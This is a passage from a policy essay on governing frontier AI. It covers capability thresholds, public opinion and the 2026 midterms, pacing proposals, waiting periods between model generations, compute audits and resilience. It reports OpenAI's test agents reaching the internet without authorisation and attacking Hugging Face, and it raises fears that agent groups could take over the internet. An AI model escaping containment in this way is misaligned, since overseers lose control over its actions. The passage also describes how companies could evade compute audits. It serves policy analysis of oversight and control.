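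The threshold also creates a record, which is most useful if officials have to complete it before they act. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision have a written record of the evidence, the objections and the person who decided, so that anyone who overrode a warning would be named. Officials could keep the record's contents secret for a stated reason and period, but never its existence. Such a rule would have exposed the weakness of the Pentagon's case immediately, because Michael wrote the memo three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin treated that sequence as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

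A record only makes officials answerable, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. Someone else has to be able to impose a consequence. Lin could do so because the supply chain law required the Pentagon to justify its decision by showing in writing that milder measures wouldn't work. A frontier AI law could likewise require anyone who departs from a threshold to justify the decision in writing, whether they release a model that exceeds it or block one that doesn't.

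No threshold can bind an authority that has the power to repeal it. Its designers can only make repeal slower and more public. A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon, while repealing a federal statute normally takes a vote in both houses of Congress. Rules set by several jurisdictions are harder still to remove. If the federal government abolished all its duties on AI developers, a developer that sells in the EU would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act, and California's law would stand until Congress or a court displaced it.

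A court's speed matters as much as its formal power. Lin had issued a temporary order for Anthropic earlier in the year, but the final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's announcement, just as the phase-out period was ending. An emergency restriction or waiver can do most of its damage in much less time than that. To preserve the government's power to respond to a sudden danger, a law could let officials act at once but make their decision lapse after, say, 30 days unless they publish reasons that a court can examine.

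## Withstanding swings in public opinion

Courts and legislatures can slow attempts to override a safeguard, but it is unlikely to last if voters reject it and is easy to drop if they have forgotten it. Public opinion affects safety rules through elections, which decide who writes and repeals them. It also affects companies directly, because they don't want to lose customers, staff or investors. For example, while Anthropic's promise to pause existed, fear of public criticism gave the company a reason to keep it. A visible accident can, within days, lead people who had never thought about a technology to demand action.

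### How alarm and neglect spread

People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how this can set off a chain reaction they called an availability cascade. News coverage makes a danger easier to remember, so more people believe in it and talk about it, which leads to more coverage. Some people know little about the danger and assume everyone else has a good reason to worry. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to better protect civil servants from sudden mass demands for new rules. The same process could presumably also spread the belief that a danger is a hoax.

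In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the accidents that often start such reactions. He calls these "focusing events", meaning sudden, rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. They are more likely to change policy if an organised group already has proposals. The attack on Hugging Face fits most of this definition, but it injured nobody, so there was no large group of victims to campaign for new rules.

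Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident is a plausible case of over-reaction. In 2010 the German parliament had extended the working lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. Her party still lost a state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks later, and in June parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. The accident had not changed the likelihood of a tsunami in Germany, but Merkel argued that if such an accident could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan, experts had underestimated the remaining risk. Coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths linked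 to air pollution.

Social media is a case of under-reaction. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's argument that years of debate after the 2016 election produced no meaningful regulation from Congress, which left the job mostly to judges and juries. Congress did pass narrower measures, such as a 2025 law on intimate images shared without consent. The harms of social media built up gradually, with no single event as obvious as a reactor accident.

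AI regulation could fail first through years of neglect and then through a hasty rule that doesn't fit the danger. If a tested threshold is available before an accident, legislators can adopt it quickly instead of inventing one under pressure.

### What Americans say they want

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults in a September AP-NORC Center poll said AI was developing "too fast". Americans are also fairly gloomy about AI's effects. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*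 (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an index based on more than 7,300 adults surveyed between October 1 and 26 put their attitude to AI at 42 out of 100.

In the survey result most often cited in favour of safety rules, Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of about 3,000 adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed AI development. That is strong support, but because the question combined safety with data security, someone who cared only about the privacy of medical records could have agreed without wanting any limit on dangerous abilities. Gallup also didn't name a particular rule in the question, such as a three-month halt, or say who would pay for it.

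Most Americans are unwilling to let AI companies regulate themselves. Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports that 71% wanted regulation and only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they had built. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Most threshold regimes leave much of that work to the developer.

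The public and the people who build frontier models also differ in what they expect AI to be able to do in the future. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

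Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models, but they work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and those who answered may be more optimistic than those who didn't. The gap still matters for safeguards that a company must build before a dangerous model exists. Someone who expects that model in 2028 has a good reason to support building them now, which may seem like a waste to someone who expects it in 2050. If the staff are right, public opinion could change quickly when the abilities arrive, perhaps too late for safeguards that take years to build.

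### Why broad support may not produce a law

A politician cares how many people will change their vote over an issue, which can be very different from how many have an opinion on it. Suppose 66% of voters favour a safety rule and 12% oppose it, as in Navigator's poll on regulation in general. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over the rule, a politician who backs it gains 0.66% of the electorate and loses 1.2%. The switching rates are invented, but they show how a small, intense minority can beat a large majority that mostly cares about other issues.

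The benefits of a safety rule are also spread thinly, while its costs fall on a few companies. Suppose a rule is worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults, or $2.6 billion in total, and costs five developers $200 million a year each. The country gains a net $1.6 billion a year. Yet hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning for $10, but each developer could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk because nobody can identify the people a safeguard has saved.

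A few donors have given large sums to the AI industry's side, but the other side has organised too. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, for a network of groups that mostly opposes state regulation. Gage also counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused campaign groups on the 2026 elections, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour AI safety or oppose the power of big technology companies. These figures exclude lobbying over the details of bills, where companies have an advantage because few voters are watching.

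### What the midterms decided

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue. Both parties campaigned on it, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Democrats attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for data center developers, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI. AI also seemed to add to wider worries about job losses, electricity bills and corruption. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed, partly because similar-sounding polls gave very different results. In the table, the first two results come from Hashim and colleagues, the third from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and the last from Gage.

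| Poll | What voters were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for their vote, in a free choice | Less than 0.5% named AI or data centers; 22% named the economy |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% picked AI, the lowest of all the options |
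| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

These results can all be right because the polls asked different questions. The first two asked voters for the single most important issue, and Cygnal's ranked AI against other issues. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers directly, so a voter could call them a major factor and still care much more about prices. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on exit polls of this kind, which are better evidence that voters cared about data centers than that the issue changed the result.

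Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Some evidence supports this. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI industry groups lost. But Republicans did badly almost everywhere, and Newton also blames high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That seems the safest reading, since we can't know how the election would have gone without the data centers.

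The ballot measures are much clearer, because voters answered a direct question. They chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. Their reasons may have included noise, water, electricity bills and distrust of technology companies. The measures did not limit model capabilities.

### Do nearer worries crowd out catastrophe?

Catastrophic risk ranks low among the public's fears about AI. In Anthropic's large survey, 64% of Americans worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear, according to The Decoder. 凤凰网 reports that people were much more likely to worry about criminal use and surveillance than about AI acting on its own. In a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab also found that reading about AI's environmental harms motivated people most to act, while reading about human extinction motivated them least.

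People can rank an issue below others and still care about it, though. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. They tested whether catastrophe distracts people from nearer problems, so their result is only indirect evidence about whether nearer problems distract people from catastrophe.

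Legislators have time to address only some of the public's worries. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters to judge the new Congress by how AI policy affects their daily lives, which could favour bills on jobs and electricity over rules for unreleased models. They also expect Democrats to divide over AI policy. Hashim is more hopeful and predicts a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Based on early results, Democrats could have had 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto.

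Opposition to data centers could also slow frontier development, even without a safety law. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity. Moratoria would be a crude way to pace development because they would slow harmless and dangerous models equally. Newton notes that developers can build elsewhere. They can also keep improving their models in their existing data centers, because training methods keep getting more efficient.

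Popular concerns about AI seem most likely to help reduce catastrophic risk when a single rule addresses both. A requirement to report serious incidents, for example, could cover both a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm and an agent that escapes from a test. A ban on local data centers would address only the popular concerns.

### How people may interpret a threshold

A company that announces a threshold result also sends the public a message about danger, which people may misread. None of the polls above measured how people understand these announcements, so most of what follows is conjecture supported by comparisons with other warnings.

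People may take "below the threshold" to mean "safe". American flood maps suggest how this could happen. Buyers with federally backed mortgages must have flood insurance for homes inside the mapped high-risk zone. Few people outside the zone buy it, although in some recent years over 40% of claims to the government's flood insurance programme came from there. Price and the lack of a legal requirement may explain much of this, so it is only weak evidence that people outside the zone believe they are safe. With AI, distrust may limit false reassurance, since few Americans trust AI companies. Developers could still help by publishing how close a model came to the threshold and what the test might have missed.

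People may take a "Critical" rating for advertising, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Center for AI Safety has similarly accused Anthropic of warning about self-improvement while promoting it to investors. But warnings can also frighten people. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks public warnings from AI executives have reinforced anxiety about the technology. A rating is more credible when the company gives something up by issuing it and outsiders can check it. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra met both conditions to some extent, since the company restricted access to the model and the AI Security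 Institute later supported the rating.

The third possible misreading is that a line meant nothing because models have repeatedly crossed it without a disaster. A year without a disaster is very weak evidence for that conclusion. In the earlier example of biological attacks, the expected number of successes was 0.02 a year without the new model and 0.06 with it. The chance of a year with no successes is therefore e^(−0.02) ≈ 98% without the model and e^(−0.06) ≈ 94% with it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 49% after one year with no successful attacks, and to 45% after five. If safeguards were in place, those years are even weaker evidence, because the safeguards may have prevented successful attacks.

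Many people probably don't reason this way. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Later research on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings has had mixed results. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 are another discouraging precedent. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and in 2009 an official task force found that the public had too little confidence in the system. The government replaced it in 2011.

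Capability ratings could go the same way if every new frontier model is rated "High" or "Critical" and customers notice no difference. A developer can reduce that risk by saying, with each rating, what the model can now do, which safeguards changed as a result, and what evidence would lead it to lower the rating.

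## Adding what thresholds lack

A capability threshold sets the point at which safeguards are required, but doesn't limit how quickly companies reach that point. It also needs someone to enforce it, and it leaves people exposed to models it doesn't cover. In 2026, people inside and outside the AI industry proposed several measures to fill these gaps. Many are forms of pacing, which means slowing or spacing out frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

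### From an open letter to a plan for legislation

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but said it was less clear how much this would speed up AI or create severe risks. It still favoured some preparation, partly because a backlash against AI could otherwise produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centers.

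In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents might behave, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that an extra year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

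Other leaders responded warmly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. This support is encouraging, but a company gives up little by offering it until someone proposes a date and a number.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry shouldn't police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. On November 30, Amodei proposed legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The table lists the proposal's five parts, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, beside the gaps they could fill.

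| Part of the plan | What the law would require | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Danger before release |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Companies judging their own models |
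| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's | Outsiders seeing only what the company selects |
| A speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model can help build the next | AI research outrunning safety work |
| Pacing the frontier | Thresholds that block more capable models unless safety and security have improved to match | Companies carrying on without adequate safeguards |

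Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that it is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic describes all these steps as experimental, and its 14-day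 waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would check whether staff keep the company's safety commitments. They would also report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. This would address a weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI chose the dates and controlled the evidence. An evaluator already at the company in late May might have heard about the first unauthorised internet access and asked why the tests were still running.

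Access helps an evaluator find a problem but not stop it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think evaluators lack the independence and powers that supervisors have. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a fund to which all the labs contribute. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop the work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

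They also propose a test for any company that says someone can stop its models. The company has to name the person who decides and give the date when the arrangement took effect. It has to provide a number outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It also has to describe a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there hasn't been one.

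OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes partly meets this test. It would come closer if OpenAI named who decides and published how often staff had paused and for how long each time. As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no lab that described anyone outside the company who could stop any of its work.

Embedded evaluators can fail without anyone dismissing them. Their contract may gradually exclude the most sensitive projects, or set conditions for a stop that are never met in practice. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Boeing, which checked its own 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

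### A public power to stop training

If a government can block a training run, it doesn't have to accept a company's own choice of threshold. A company also has much less to gain from racing ahead if an official can halt its model, and a careful company can wait without losing ground to domestic rivals.

How much this helps depends on what the government has to prove. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording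 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The advocates had a good case. Officials who learned in late May that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission could easily have shown that containment had failed, though they would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent. A law could allow a temporary stop on evidence of failed containment and require the developer to show that it had fixed the problem before restarting.

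Amodei's November plan is stronger than the leaked bill on all three points. It calls for government or licensed testers and a power to block training, and Lotz quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states could build on. But these are principles, and companies can weaken a bill through its definitions and exceptions, so the revised text will better show what Anthropic supports.

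*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The plan would spare small companies far from the frontier, which weakens the usual version of this complaint. A slowdown could still protect Anthropic's lead, and a company catching up would face costly new duties just as it became a serious competitor. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but they don't show that the rules are unnecessary, especially as the rules could stop Anthropic's own training.

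Sacks had already argued in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline companies instead of a system of approvals. One advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous. But a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible could pay only $1 trillion, it would bear only a fifth of the cost and have too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability therefore works much better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes.

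A regulator may be too timid to use a stop power, or may misuse it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI regulator might hesitate in the same way, particularly if it had never ordered a small stop before. It might also misuse the power by issuing an order like the one in June that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 without a published standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the power to a short public list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated capability, and letting agents work outside an isolated test environment. The last item fits the Hugging Face incident well.

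### Waiting periods between generations

A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic's version lets staff use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

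If the wait lasts W days and building the next model takes T days, the largest number of generations in a year is

365 / (W + T)

| Wait | If training is instant | If each model takes 30 days to build |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8 |
| 60 days | 6 | 4 |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 1.2 |

A "generation" here means a model that helps build its successor after completing its wait. A company could release models more often by running overlapping projects, but the limit would still apply to each chain of models building models. Even if training became instant, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only about four to six generations a year.

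A waiting period between generations limits how many there can be in a year, but not how much each one speeds up research. If each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, four generations would make it about 5 times as fast (1.5⁴) and six about 11 times (1.5⁶). A country could therefore obey the waiting period and still have a year of extremely rapid progress.

The wait also delays progress by less than its length might suggest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was small because researchers kept using the best AI that had finished its wait, which was only slightly worse than the new one. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but researchers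 at any real company would also keep working with the earlier AI. At the same ratio, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two from pacing, so the wait would probably have to start at 60 to 90 days and then get longer.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out how a law might do this. The developer would file a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended, though it could continue training it. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or very long tasks, take longer to find. An auditor could allow early use of one named version in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing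 damage.

The rule needs a careful definition of a "much stronger" model. If a company compared each version with the one before, it could divide a large improvement into many small ones and never have to wait. annawang avoids this by comparing each version with the last model to complete its wait, so the small improvements add up.

The length of the wait should also depend on how long it takes to check a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to publish how long it takes to build each generation and how long an independent team takes to complete a predefined review. Suppose a company builds a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to review each. After a year the company has built six models and the team has reviewed four. A fixed wait of 60 days would let this backlog grow. It would be better to set a minimum wait and also require a completed review, although a company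 could then press for a narrow review that is easy to finish.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but would require companies to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Otherwise, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because preparing a model for customers slows research and the leading company may gain more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. Public use would show outsiders what the model could do and might reveal problems the company had missed. Patel also argues that if a company can't trust its monitors to protect the public, it shouldn't trust them while the model builds its successor.

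That last argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for misuse. A stranger might trick a model into helping design a pathogen even if the model is fairly safe with vetted staff. Release would also let rivals copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Patel would let companies build safeguards first and allow public models to refuse advanced AI research, which reduces both problems. If general release were too dangerous, a regulator could also accept a long release to a varied group of outside users.

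### Limiting and measuring research computing

A more direct way to slow AI research is to limit the computing that companies use for it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes doing this only if automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This would harm society much less than switching the computers off, since people could still use existing models.

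*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates the change with two hypothetical disclosures. Without pacing, a company spends 66% of its computing on improving capabilities. With pacing, it spends 20% on capabilities and 51% on serving customers. The rule would need to limit the amount of computing spent on capabilities as well as the share, because if the company's total computing doubled every year, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after about 21 months.

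Better methods could undo the limit sooner. Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that companies could use the time during a limit on pretraining to find better ways to train, and the same applies here. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, they would take about eight months to make up for a cut from 66% to 20%. The cut should slow those improvements, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

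AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers limiting each company's assessed risk instead of its computing power. Companies could then advance whenever they had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to adopt safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk limit would be ideal, but that its reliance on subjective judgement would make it easier for a hostile government to abuse or an incompetent one to mishandle. A computing limit is cruder but much easier to check. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, so either limit would probably need a law.

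The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says computing power is a good thing to verify because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have very large amounts of it. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step way to account for it.

1. The company logs every job in GPU-hours, the number of hours that its AI chips spend on the job. An entry for research records who owns the job, which code and data it uses, and any other jobs or agents it starts.
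2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and people. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities. The company picks these at random, giving projects that use more computing a greater chance of selection.
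4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

If 10% of the computing in the supposedly harmless category were really capabilities research, the random sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including some of it. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one report and nearly 100% over a year of fortnightly reports, if each drew a fresh sample. But an auditor would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from its description and records.

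The same log could help verify a waiting period, because it records which model each internal job used. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a real slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack and are particularly worried about two that don't require anyone to lie outright. A company could use outside computing that its log doesn't cover, or it could classify capabilities research as something else. Executives might also lie, or staff might hide work from their own leaders. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't using unlogged outside computing or misclassifying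 capabilities research.

They argue that with stronger auditing the error would be only about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a company limited to 20% could use 26% for capabilities, or 30% more than the rule allowed. This is a large breach, but an auditor could still easily tell that company from one that had stayed at 66%. The estimate comes from a proposal, and no company has yet tried to defeat the full system. A trial with a team paid to hide research would show whether 6% is realistic.

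### Verification between countries

Checking a rival country is harder than auditing a willing company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987. But AI chips are harder to inspect than missiles, because the same chips can be used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. Accurate logs from known data centers also would not reveal a secret one. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI would have a strong reason to cheat, and one that complied would have to justify the delay in better medicines to its citizens every year.

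The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no written statement of this. Neither country has announced a limit on training.

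An incident channel is still useful because either country could warn the other about escaped agents before the other mistook them for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't solve the problem of one country slowing down alone. Parekh notes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 60-day waiting period delayed them by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, American labs would lose between about a third and two-thirds of that lead.

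### Resilience in society at large

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations adopt it, which will be slower. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They therefore put institutional reform first, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

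Resilience means making attacks and accidents less likely to cause harm and easier to recover from. Hospitals can keep working backups, software makers can repair flaws faster, and health agencies can detect outbreaks earlier. These measures reduce harm from models that no threshold covers, including ones anyone can download. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of attacks that use its model, but 40% of all attacks use a different model. The safeguards then stop only 54% of all attacks (0.9 × 60%). If better defences also halve the damage from each successful attack, whichever model it uses, the remaining harm falls from 46% of the original to 23%.

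Resilience can also deal with hazards that nobody thought to list. After AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, limits on those models could slow others in learning the methods, but only replacing the vulnerable algorithms would remove those weaknesses.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that this work needs more attention, and much of it would be worth paying for even if AI progress stopped. But the work is slow. A hospital may keep using old software for years after someone has published a fix. No single company has much reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone. The gradual spread of AI through society also gives little protection against an accident inside a lab. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test, before any customer had used the main model involved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research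 seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

How much to rely on resilience therefore depends on the harm. For phishing or ordinary cyberattacks, societies can learn from each incident and improve their defences. They can't recover from a permanent loss of control, so resilience helps mainly before that point, when secure systems might stop an escaped agent from gaining the computing power and access it needs.
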